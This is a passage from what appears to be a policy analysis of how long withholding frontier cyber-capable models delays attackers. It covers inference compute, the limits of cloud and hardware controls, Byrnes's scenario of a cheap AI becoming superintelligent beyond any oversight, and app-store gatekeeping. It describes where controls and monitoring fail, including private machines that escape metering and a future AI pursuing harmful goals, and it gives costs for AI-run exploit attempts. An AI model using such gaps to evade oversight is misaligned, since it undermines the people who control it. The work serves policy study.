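Withholding Mythos Preview delayed people with servers by a little under five months in building exploits. People with only gaming cards are still waiting, though they could avoid the wait by renting a server. Even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which is eight times Epoch's limit for an RTX 5090. GLM-5.3 itself would have to be about 19 times smaller to fit. If the number of parameters needed for a given performance keeps halving every three and a half months, as the study that Osman cites found, shrinking it that much will take another 15 months. The total wait would then be about 20 months, ending in late 2027. The study measured performance on exam questions and short programs, so the wait for cyber skills could be longer.

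### What keeps the lag short

The lag depends partly on how much smaller developers can learn from the leaders' models. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to transfer much of a reasoning model's ability, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller models gain less from this training. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a graduate-level science exam, while models trained on its output scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

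Providers could lengthen the lag by keeping their strongest models away from rivals who want to copy them. GLM-5.3 raises doubts about this approach, since Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai credits all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training, which included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai's account is right, a lab can reach this level mainly through practice. That account does not rule out that Z.ai also learned from the output of models that were open to customers.

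The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to release their models' weights. In Anthropic's test with 100 programs, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero. At the end of September, the claim that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview therefore depended on one company, Z.ai. If Z.ai had not released GLM-5.3's weights, the best open-weight model on ExploitBench might have been Kimi K3, which CAISI scored at 32%.

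Companies change their minds about publishing model weights. Epoch describes how Meta went from promoting open models to preparing a closed one, while the Chinese company Baidu went the other way after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, and Z.ai had not published the weights of GLM-5.4 by late November. If two or three companies stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow by months, though any other developer that wanted customers' attention could shorten it again by publishing its own.

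Differences in computing power could also lengthen the lag. American companies are building far larger data centers than their Chinese rivals, who face export controls. Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's founders, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but the measurements do not yet show it growing.

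### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Without access controls, attackers could have used the model to look for the same flaws starting in April. But the figure counts flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix.

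The last step, installing the fix, is often slow. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or a factory controller may run old software for years. Anthropic notes that a large share of real harm comes from vulnerabilities that are already public but that only some device owners have patched. AI models also speed up attacks on these vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recent Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw, and combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Each published fix therefore gives attackers an opportunity to exploit the flaw before everyone installs the fix, and more fixes create more of these opportunities.

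A five-month delay therefore helps protect software that updates automatically but does little for equipment that hardly anyone updates. Owners of such equipment gain more from measures that work against any attacker, such as taking it off the internet. In its July analysis, AISI repeated advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to put such basic security measures in place.

Access to the strongest models could give defenders a lasting advantage as well as a head start. If closed models stay ahead, a defender with the newest one can keep finding flaws before attackers with open-weight models do. This only helps organisations that have access, and Glasswing was a small program. When an open-weight model catches up, attackers gain the same ability, but so do the many defenders who lacked access. Z.ai itself used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source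 projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

### Biology

None of these studies measured a lag in skills relevant to biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI's tests of general science provide only indirect evidence. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On harder olympiad problems, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. Access controls can therefore do little to limit access to textbook knowledge. These tests do not measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work, where the gap may be larger. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

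Developing a vaccine takes longer than patching a browser. The first Covid-19 vaccine, developed at record speed, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to its first authorisation, even though its makers knew which virus they were fighting. A lag of four to seven months would have ended before that vaccine was ready.

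## Whether heavy computing at the time of use keeps the best AI in data centers

Tests of the lag usually give every model the same budget. AISI, for example, allowed each model five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Outside a test, a company with a data center can use far more computing on a task than someone with one machine. If the extra computing makes a model much better, publishing its weights gives away less capability than the lag suggests, and the strongest AI stays with whoever owns the chips.

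### How extra computing improves a result

A model can use more computing by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from around 20% to around 80% with about 100 times as much computing per question, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The factor of 100 is a rough reading of a chart that OpenAI published without numbers on the computing axis.

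A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. The user also needs a way to recognise a success. A user can check whether an exploit works by running it, but picking the best of 60 business plans may be nearly as hard as writing a good one.

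A third way is to use a team of agents, which are models that work in a loop, using tools and choosing each step based on the results of the last. One agent might plan the work while others search for information, write code or check the others' work. A single job can take hundreds of calls to the model.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Oxford University researcher Toby Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing when a model performs a task can help as much as using three to ten times as much to train it. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Ord expects the extra computing to help most with tasks that have many steps or checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

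### The case that data centers keep the advantage

If a new model needs 100 times as much computing per task as an equally capable model that relies on training alone, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Someone who steals the weights still has to pay for this computing, so the theft saves them relatively little. By the same reasoning, Ord thinks both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models would shrink, though only "somewhat".

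Access to the most capable AI would then depend more on money. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI used to be like Coca-Cola, which is the same for a president and a beggar. In his view, that ended when OpenAI introduced a subscription that cost ten times as much as its existing one. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a terrorist group that stole a frontier model would struggle to pay for much output from it, and that if two countries had the same model, the one with more chips could win.

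Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for checks on cloud customers, agreed in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that inference scaling could increase demand for computing exponentially. The conversation left open whether China had enough chips to serve models that rely on it to many users.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even spending on this scale may not be enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the strongest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

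Ord's conclusion depends on when developers use the extra computing. They can also use it during training, by having a model reason at great length and then training a new model to reach the same answers directly. Google DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. The program searched thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate those moves, then repeated the process. After 40 days, the network played at professional level without any search, with a rating of 3,055. With search, it reached 5,185, far above any human.

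AlphaGo Zero's network kept much of what the search had found, and anyone with a copy would have had that skill without running the search again. But a player with enough computing power to run the search as well was still much stronger. Ord noted in 2025 that no company had yet shown that repeatedly alternating search and training in this way works for language models.

He also warns that heavy inference could weaken customer checks, data-center monitoring and export controls. Training a frontier model works best in one large data center, but a company can spread inference over many smaller ones, so more companies could supply the computing.

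### A 100-million-token attack on one machine

AISI's cyber tests illustrate the price of heavy inference. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' list prices, such a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so the actual costs for those may differ.

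For the network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, $85 is a little over $4 per hour of the expert's time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that inference costs may rise because models need more computing for the same task or because they are taking on larger tasks. The second reason probably explains much of the cost here.

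An agent processes its whole transcript again at every step, so a run with a 100,000-token transcript and 1,000 steps reaches 100 million tokens even though the model has written only a small part of them. The computer can store its intermediate results for the old text and reuse them, so providers charge much less for those tokens. A machine that writes 40 tokens a second would need 29 days to write 100 million tokens, but the run would take far less time because most of its tokens are old text.

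AISI's bill suggests that the model wrote relatively little. Anthropic's list prices for these Opus models were $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million read for the first time and $0.50 per million reused. Reusing 100 million tokens costs $50, which leaves $35 of the bill. If all $35 paid for writing, the model wrote about 1.4 million tokens, which would take about ten hours at 40 tokens a second.

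This speed is realistic for GLM-5.2 on the eight workstation cards described earlier. Reading the weights alone would limit them to 90 tokens a second. In a conventional design, the cards must also read about 26 GB of stored results for a 100,000-token transcript, which lowers the limit to 39.

The machine can save time by working on several runs at once, because it reads the weights only once for all of them. It still has to read each run's transcript separately. With ten runs, the cards read about 280 GB to write ten tokens, so they write about 64 tokens a second in total. Newer model designs that store less for each transcript would gain more from running several at once. The table assumes that GLM-5.2 writes as much as Opus did, and it leaves out the time for reading new text and waiting for tools.

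| What the machine does | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One run, if all the tokens were new | 100 million | 29 days |
| One run, reusing old text | 1.4 million | 10 hours |
| Ten runs, one after another | 14 million | 4 days |
| Ten runs at once | 14 million | 2.5 days |

AISI gave each model ten runs, so one private machine could repeat the whole experiment in less than a week. Buying the machine for this purpose makes little financial sense, because the cards cost nearly $70,000 at 2025 prices, as much as about 1,500 runs at Z.ai's list price. The buyer is mostly paying for privacy, or to avoid anyone who could refuse the requests.

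More computing does not make up for a missing skill. An attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but V4-Pro did worse on the network than even an older, weaker Claude model. AISI also checked whether a higher token limit would change its comparison on short tasks. It raised the limit from 12.5 million tokens per task, spread over five attempts, to 50 million, and used all 96 tasks instead of 70. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before, so the gap did not widen, at least up to that limit.

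### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

In a separate essay, Ord argued that the cost of heavy inference would persist. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions. Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, so users have to pay for that reasoning each time. He also thinks it is an expensive way to improve a model. On OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much of this training raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much training.

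Epoch AI agrees that the newest abilities often require long, costly reasoning, but expects them to get cheaper as smaller models learn to match larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chip prices fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

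Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given task falls five- to tenfold each year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would then cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen remarkably fast. But they found that much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with more costly models, which supports Ord's description of the frontier.

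Epoch AI's estimate is weaker for small models. Epoch AI says that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in real use, and that models below some size may be unable to act as capable agents. It also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because the figure comes from a few points on charts without numbers and because training methods have probably improved since.

Someone who keeps the same machine can download a better model or one that reasons more briefly, but they don't benefit from cheaper chips unless they buy new ones. The FrontierMath saving might not carry over to a small machine, because GPT-5.2's higher price per token suggests that each token took more computing.

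Ord and Epoch AI mostly describe different things. Ord discusses the price of the best available ability, which can stay high as long as each new model takes on harder tasks, while Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed ability over time. An attacker who can do enough damage with last year's ability will pay steadily less for it. But the high starting price keeps out attackers with little money for a while, even when the weights are public, which gives defenders more time.

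### Peak capability and scale

One agent's peak capability is the hardest thing it can do, given enough time. Scale is the number of agents an owner can run at once. Ord gives a formula that helps to separate them. Leaving out the training that follows the main run, it is

total computing ≈ parameters × training tokens + answers × parameters × tokens per answer

For a model like GPT-4, he assumes 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Ten billion answers then take as much computing as training did. If each answer is 10,000 times as long, they take 10,000 times as much computing as training.

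Someone with a single question needs only 10^19 operations for a 10-million-token answer, a millionth of the computation used in training. A machine that writes 40 tokens a second would finish it in three days. Ord therefore warns that heavy inference may increase the danger from people who need only a few successes, because more models could reach the necessary level of capability.

Repeated attempts are most clearly useful for finding and exploiting a flaw in widely used software. An attacker can install a copy of the program and let an agent fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, and one working exploit may be enough to attack many victims. But on a live network, each failed attempt can set off an alarm. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so results from them probably overstate how much repeated attempts help against live networks.

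The argument seems weaker for Ord's own example, information about chemical or biological weapons. A model can write a thousand versions of a laboratory procedure, but someone has to test which ones work, and each test may take weeks of skilled labor. Ord says that extra computing helps most when the answer is easy to check.

Data centers matter much more when many tasks must run at once or finish quickly. A company with thousands of chips can look for flaws in thousands of programs at once and may find them before a patient attacker with one server does. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. Matching the lowest figure would take 3.3 million machines running ten agents each.

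The same company can also try a thousand approaches to one hard problem in an hour, while the owner of a single server would need weeks or months. This speed matters when there is a deadline, for example when an attacker wants to exploit a flaw before users install the fix. Without a deadline, the single server can reach the same result if it runs the same model. For users who can wait, the data center's advantage therefore comes mostly from closed models' private weights and from the large amount of memory that large open-weight models need.

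### Controls on inference and where they stop

Governments could also regulate how people use models after training. In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty ways to do this, based on the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. Six monitor use, seven restrict it and seven verify what happened.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, identifying accounts, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, filtering answers, suspending a customer |
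| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from a protected area of the hardware that a particular model ran; logs showing which experts a mixture-of-experts model used |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

"Deployable" means only that a major provider already sells or uses the basic technology, not that the control would stop a determined opponent. Ansari therefore also judged the controls by the opponent's resources. Thirteen of the twenty work adequately against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against one with the resources of a state.

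None of the twenty measures works adequately against a state that runs models on its own servers. Seventeen fail outright, and three, including rate limits, offer partial protection. Ansari argues that even such a state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, and the limits would apply there. This seems to overstate the protection in the case of open-weight models, which a state with enough chips can run without any platform. But a rate limit could restrict how many agents a group with fewer chips adds by renting, even if it can't restrict what one agent does on the group's own machine.

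The ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty for readiness and agreed on five, but nobody else checked the ratings against opponents. The ratings cover only commercial providers, and Ansari treats private machines as a gap in their coverage.

Most of the controls need a company between the user and the model. Cloud platforms can make the most use of them, because they can meter, filter and cut off every request they handle. A model on a customer's own computer sends no requests through a platform, so those controls stop working. Systems such as Petals split one model across many people's computers, and Ansari notes that someone could at least monitor the network connecting them. For a single offline machine, which has no such network, Ansari falls back on controlling the chips.

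## What happens to access controls if new kinds of AI need little computing

Capable models that run on private machines today were first trained in data centers at great expense. Access controls therefore fail only after a delay, and a government that monitors the largest training runs can get warning of some dangerous models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how an AI might learn the way a brain does, expects a future kind of AI to remove both the delay and the warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes a small group with a few chips that, in two years or less, goes from an obscure research project to an AI far more capable than any person.

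### What Byrnes thinks language models lack

Byrnes's test for general intelligence is whether AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without outside help, as a group of people can. Language models can do pieces of this work, but people have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. Byrnes thinks more training will never fix this, because language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them close to what people already know but offers no clear way past it. Developers compensate with more computing and a lot of engineering for each new skill.

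People can learn new skills without a research project for each one. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, and children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy invented their own sign language. Byrnes credits a fairly simple learning method that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, applies to everything from vision to speech. The design has to fit in about 25,000 genes that also specify the rest of the body, and people whose brains evolved on the savannah later worked out farming and rockets. Nobody knows what the method is, but in June 2025 Byrnes guessed that somebody would find it in 5 to 25 years.

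The brain shows that a physical system can learn this way, but it doesn't show that the method is simple enough for a small team to find. The post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* challenges a related inference, which compares a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours with self-driving systems that train on billions of miles. Byrnes agreed that the comparison is unfair because the teenager brings years of other experience, but replied that his own argument starts from what AI cannot yet do. Those limits have moved since then. Less than a year after his post, Claude Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated company network in AISI's tests, though that is still far from founding a company alone.

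### A brain on a gaming card

Byrnes had estimated the computing two years earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and he meant an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He started from the signals that pass between brain cells, at most about 10^14 a second by his estimate. If a computer needs one operation to reproduce each signal, it needs

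10^14 signals per second × 1 operation = 10^14 operations per second.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do 8.3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. Byrnes thought a programmer who understood the brain's method could manage with perhaps a hundredth of this, because copying every cell is like multiplying two numbers by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator. He argued that a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which fits on the same card. He put the chance that one gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI using the brain's method at human speed at 75%.

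One reader of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. The reader argued that because the brain's connections are sparse, most of the card's operations would be on zeros, and the AI would need about 10^17 operations a second, or about 1,200 cards. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, for an AI five years after the first one to match people.

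The amount of hardware needed depends heavily on Byrnes's factor of 100, which he says he gives without justification. If the factor also applies to the reader's figure, 12 cards would be enough, and they could fit in a small office. If it doesn't, the AI would need a sizeable data center at first.

Byrnes expects training to be cheap too. He thinks researchers would use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips for a couple of weeks. At roughly 10^15 operations a second for each chip, that comes to

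10 × 10^15 × 1.2 million seconds = 1.2 × 10^22 operations,

or about a thousandth of the EU AI Act's threshold. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rent would be about $6,700. By comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

### Why there would be no preparation time

Byrnes expects that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first version that clearly matters to superintelligence, meaning an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the same step at millions of person-years. He thinks the new approach will get little attention until it can do things that language models can't, and that by then its developers will have solved most of the hard problems. He also suspects that the system will become superintelligent while they are still testing it, before they have released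 anything.

API gatekeeping cannot apply in this scenario because there is no hosted product and no customer. The danger also changes, since Byrnes worries most that the AI itself will pursue harmful goals, and checking customers' identities cannot detect that.

Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such an AI from scratch. Knowing what every giant data center was running would therefore help a government only slightly. He fears progress by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he considers regulating them too unlikely to be worth discussing. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway, and that the courts struck the restrictions down. He also complains that because campaigns to pause AI concentrate on language models, researchers working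 on a replacement can present it as the safe alternative.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

The best-known evidence that small models can be surprisingly capable comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

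In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the models that run on gaming cards. One part of the network updates slowly and sets a plan, while another updates quickly and fills in details. The two parts alternate for a short burst, then the model produces a draft grid and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it refines the draft by feeding it back in, up to 16 times. Sapient trained HRM on the examples from 960 puzzles, along with up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each. To answer a puzzle, HRM solves all the versions, reverses the changes and takes a majority vote. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents the design as a step towards a general framework for computation.

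In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler design that replaces the two parts with a single two-layer network. Its 7 million parameters take up 14 MB at 16 bits each. TRM keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the current scratchpad, and then rewrites the draft. It repeats this process up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won first place among the competition's papers.

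| System | Parameters | Measured by | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, medium setting | Not published | ARC Prize | May 2025 | 53% |
| HRM | 27 million | Its developer | June 2025 | 41% |
| HRM | 27 million | ARC Prize | August 2025 | 32% |
| TRM | 7 million | Its developer | October 2025 | 45% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Not published | ARC Prize | July 2026 | 97.5% |

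ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used unpublished puzzles, so its tests are usually stricter than the developers' own. The last score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 8% and HRM 2%. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), scores below 5% are probably noise.

The small models scored remarkably well for their size in 2025, and TRM beat several far larger language models. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* attributes HRM's score mainly to repeated refinement and puzzle-specific training, not to a new form of general reasoning. Replacing the brain-inspired design with an ordinary network of the same size lowered the score by only about five points, while going from one round of refinement to eight doubled it. HRM still scored 31% when the testers trained it only on the example pairs of the 400 puzzles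 it would face, without the answers, so it had mostly learned those particular puzzles.

HRM identifies each puzzle by a code number and must be retrained before it can attempt a puzzle whose number was absent from its training. Users can't ask it to write an exploit either. TRM builds on the same approach, and ARC Prize notes that all the important training for each task happens at test time. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, goes further by training on one puzzle at a time.

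HRM also does a lot of computing for its small size. It may run up to 16 rounds of refinement on each of 1,000 versions of a puzzle, or 16,000 in total, before it votes on an answer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that having few parameters does not make a model's running cost proportionally small. ARC Prize paid $1.48 a puzzle to train and run HRM, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle.

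Researchers were still refining these networks in November 2026, when *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* appeared. The results support part of Byrnes's case because they show that a clever procedure can replace an enormous number of parameters on a narrow task. A small network that learned unfamiliar tasks as it went along, without retraining on examples of each one, would be much stronger evidence.

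### Why the largest developers may still get there first

According to the essay *LLM catapult*, deep learning has beaten so many benchmarks as it has scaled up that it looks like the final approach to AI. Large developers would also benefit from a method that needed less computing. If a gaming card could run a human-level AI, a data center could run a more capable one, or thousands of copies. This is similar to the performance effect that keeps today's leaders ahead.

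Byrnes answers that this lead doesn't matter for some harms. A careless group able to make and release a new pandemic virus is dangerous even if a large company has a smarter AI, and the company might not use its AI to protect everyone else. He compares this to risky experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which capable governments have failed to ban. His argument seems right for attacks that are much easier to carry out than to defend against. The lead should still help with software flaws, because a stronger AI can find and fix the same flaw first.

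Research itself also takes computing. A small team could overlook a good method because it looks unimpressive on a few chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that better methods had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the methods they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as the amount of computing grows, according to their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations also work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, even though its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B.

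Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same research. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, he estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, have made training at most about ten times more efficient. He takes this as weak evidence that once people find the right approach, they quickly get most of its potential efficiency. This evidence also concerns what happens after the discovery, which the need for large experiments could delay. He concedes that one important correction to language-model training came late partly because finding it took many massive training runs. He replies that the new approach would need so little computing that researchers could test ideas much faster, but this assumes the estimate that his critics dispute.

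The discovery could also happen inside a large company. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten expect the big AI companies to move their researchers to new approaches if scaling stalls. Byrnes thinks a startup or university group is at least as plausible a source, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones.

### Which controls would still work

If a large company found the method first, it could host the AI and vet its users, as providers do now. But it would have to keep the method secret as well as the weights. Shevlane's structured access works because a customer cannot rebuild the model from its answers. If the method cost only a few thousand dollars to apply, a departing employee's description of it could be enough for somebody else to train a new model. Byrnes thinks a company with excellent secrecy and a long lead could slow things down by months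 at best.

If a private group were the first to find a way to build capable AI with little computing, cloud checks would be unlikely to detect it. A run using ten chips for two weeks would fall far below the EU AI Act's threshold and the one Egan and Heim proposed for cloud checks. A threshold low enough to catch the run would also catch anyone who rented four such chips for five weeks. Identity records might help investigators afterwards if the group had rented the chips. If it had bought them, it would leave only a purchase record, and gaming cards are too common for a sale to be much evidence.

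Controls on physical materials and on targets don't depend on where a model runs, or on whether an attacker uses AI at all. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence, and a hospital can take a vulnerable machine off the internet. These measures would be most useful if the new AI were about as capable as a human expert, who still needs materials and access to a target. They would offer much less protection against the superintelligence Byrnes expects, which might find suppliers and weaknesses that nobody had thought to guard. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to give such an AI safe goals and test it in isolation while the approach still looks like a curiosity.

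## Operating systems, app stores and download sites as gatekeepers

People who run a model on their own device usually get it with the operating system, inside an app, or by downloading the weights from a site such as Hugging Face. These suppliers normally can't see what the user types, but they can set rules, refuse to distribute a model or app, or withdraw it later.

### Models that come with the system

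In June 2025 Apple opened the language model built into its devices to other companies' apps. MacRumors' *Apple Announces Foundation Models Framework for Developers to Leverage AI* (2025) reports that apps can send the model a prompt and get an answer offline, without paying for inference. An education app could use it to write quizzes from a student's notes. The model is small, with about 3 billion parameters in the 2025 version.

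On Android phones, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, the model of that name runs inside AICore, a system service that also keeps it up to date. Microsoft ships a small model, Phi Silica, on its Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for AI work. Apps reach the model through Windows.

In all these cases, the weights sit on the user's device, but the vendor decides how apps may use them. App developers who use Apple's model must follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails", according to a contract clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. Apple's software also screens prompts and answers, and returns an error when it flags something. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbids developers to extract Gemini Nano's weights or use the model to build a competitor, and says that built-in safety features block harmful content.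 Yet Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their own apps.

The vendor can also take a feature away. Apple's usage terms let it disable any part of its AI features without notice and end the access of anyone who breaks the terms. It has already withdrawn ImageCreator, which let apps generate pictures with the image model on the device, as of iOS 27, the 2026 iPhone system. Apple said it was refining its approach to image generation, so this was not a response to proven misuse, but it shows that a vendor can cut off a model that runs on somebody else's hardware. Like the cloud hosts that Shevlane preferred, a phone maker can change its rules after launch, at least for owners who install system updates.

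Apple keeps some of this control on its computers. The 2026 version of macOS has a command-line tool that lets other programs on the same Mac use Apple's model. In a forum post, *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes a legal notice that forbids programmatic use of the models "except as expressly permitted", and asks whether an app built on the tool would qualify. Open-weight models with permissive licences don't have this restriction, so anyone who dislikes Apple's rules can install one instead, and it will often be more capable.

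### Apps that bring their own model

An app can include a model's weights or fetch them after installation. PocketPal AI, a free app in both main app stores, downloads open-weight models from Hugging Face and runs them on the phone. The operating-system vendor controls the store but not the models' answers.

To publish in Apple's App Store, a developer opens an account, signs the app with an Apple-issued certificate, and submits it for review. The signature lets the phone confirm who made the app and that nobody has altered it. Apple can reject the app, remove it later or close the developer's account. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* make developers responsible for everything in their apps and prohibit overtly sexual material and hidden features. Reviewers can test an app that has one fixed model, but they can do much less with an app like PocketPal AI, because the user may choose a harmful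 model long after the review.

When a store removes an app, new users can't download it, but existing copies normally keep working. Apple and Google can also delete or disable installed apps, though they seldom do. In 2011 Google remotely deleted apps infected with the DroidDream malware from people's phones. In 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had used to distribute apps outside the App Store, which stopped Facebook's internal iPhone apps from opening.

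### Enforcement against "nudify" apps

The best evidence of how well the stores enforce their rules concerns apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Both stores ban these apps, and Google specifically lists those "that claim to undress people". The Tech Transparency Project, a research group run by the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, searched both stores repeatedly in 2026. Campaign for Accountability published the January results in its *TTP Report* (2026) and a follow-up in April. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, the Tech Transparency Project created accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy.

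| Report | Apps that could undress people | Total downloads of these apps | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 on Google Play, 47 in the App Store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | About 40% of the 95 apps that searches turned up | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 across both stores, all available to the boy's accounts | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The searches differed, so these counts don't show whether the number of such apps rose or fell. The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up popular general-purpose apps. Many people who downloaded the apps therefore never used them to undress anyone in an image, and only part of the revenue came from fake nudes. Dozens of apps were available each time, even though the group had published earlier findings.

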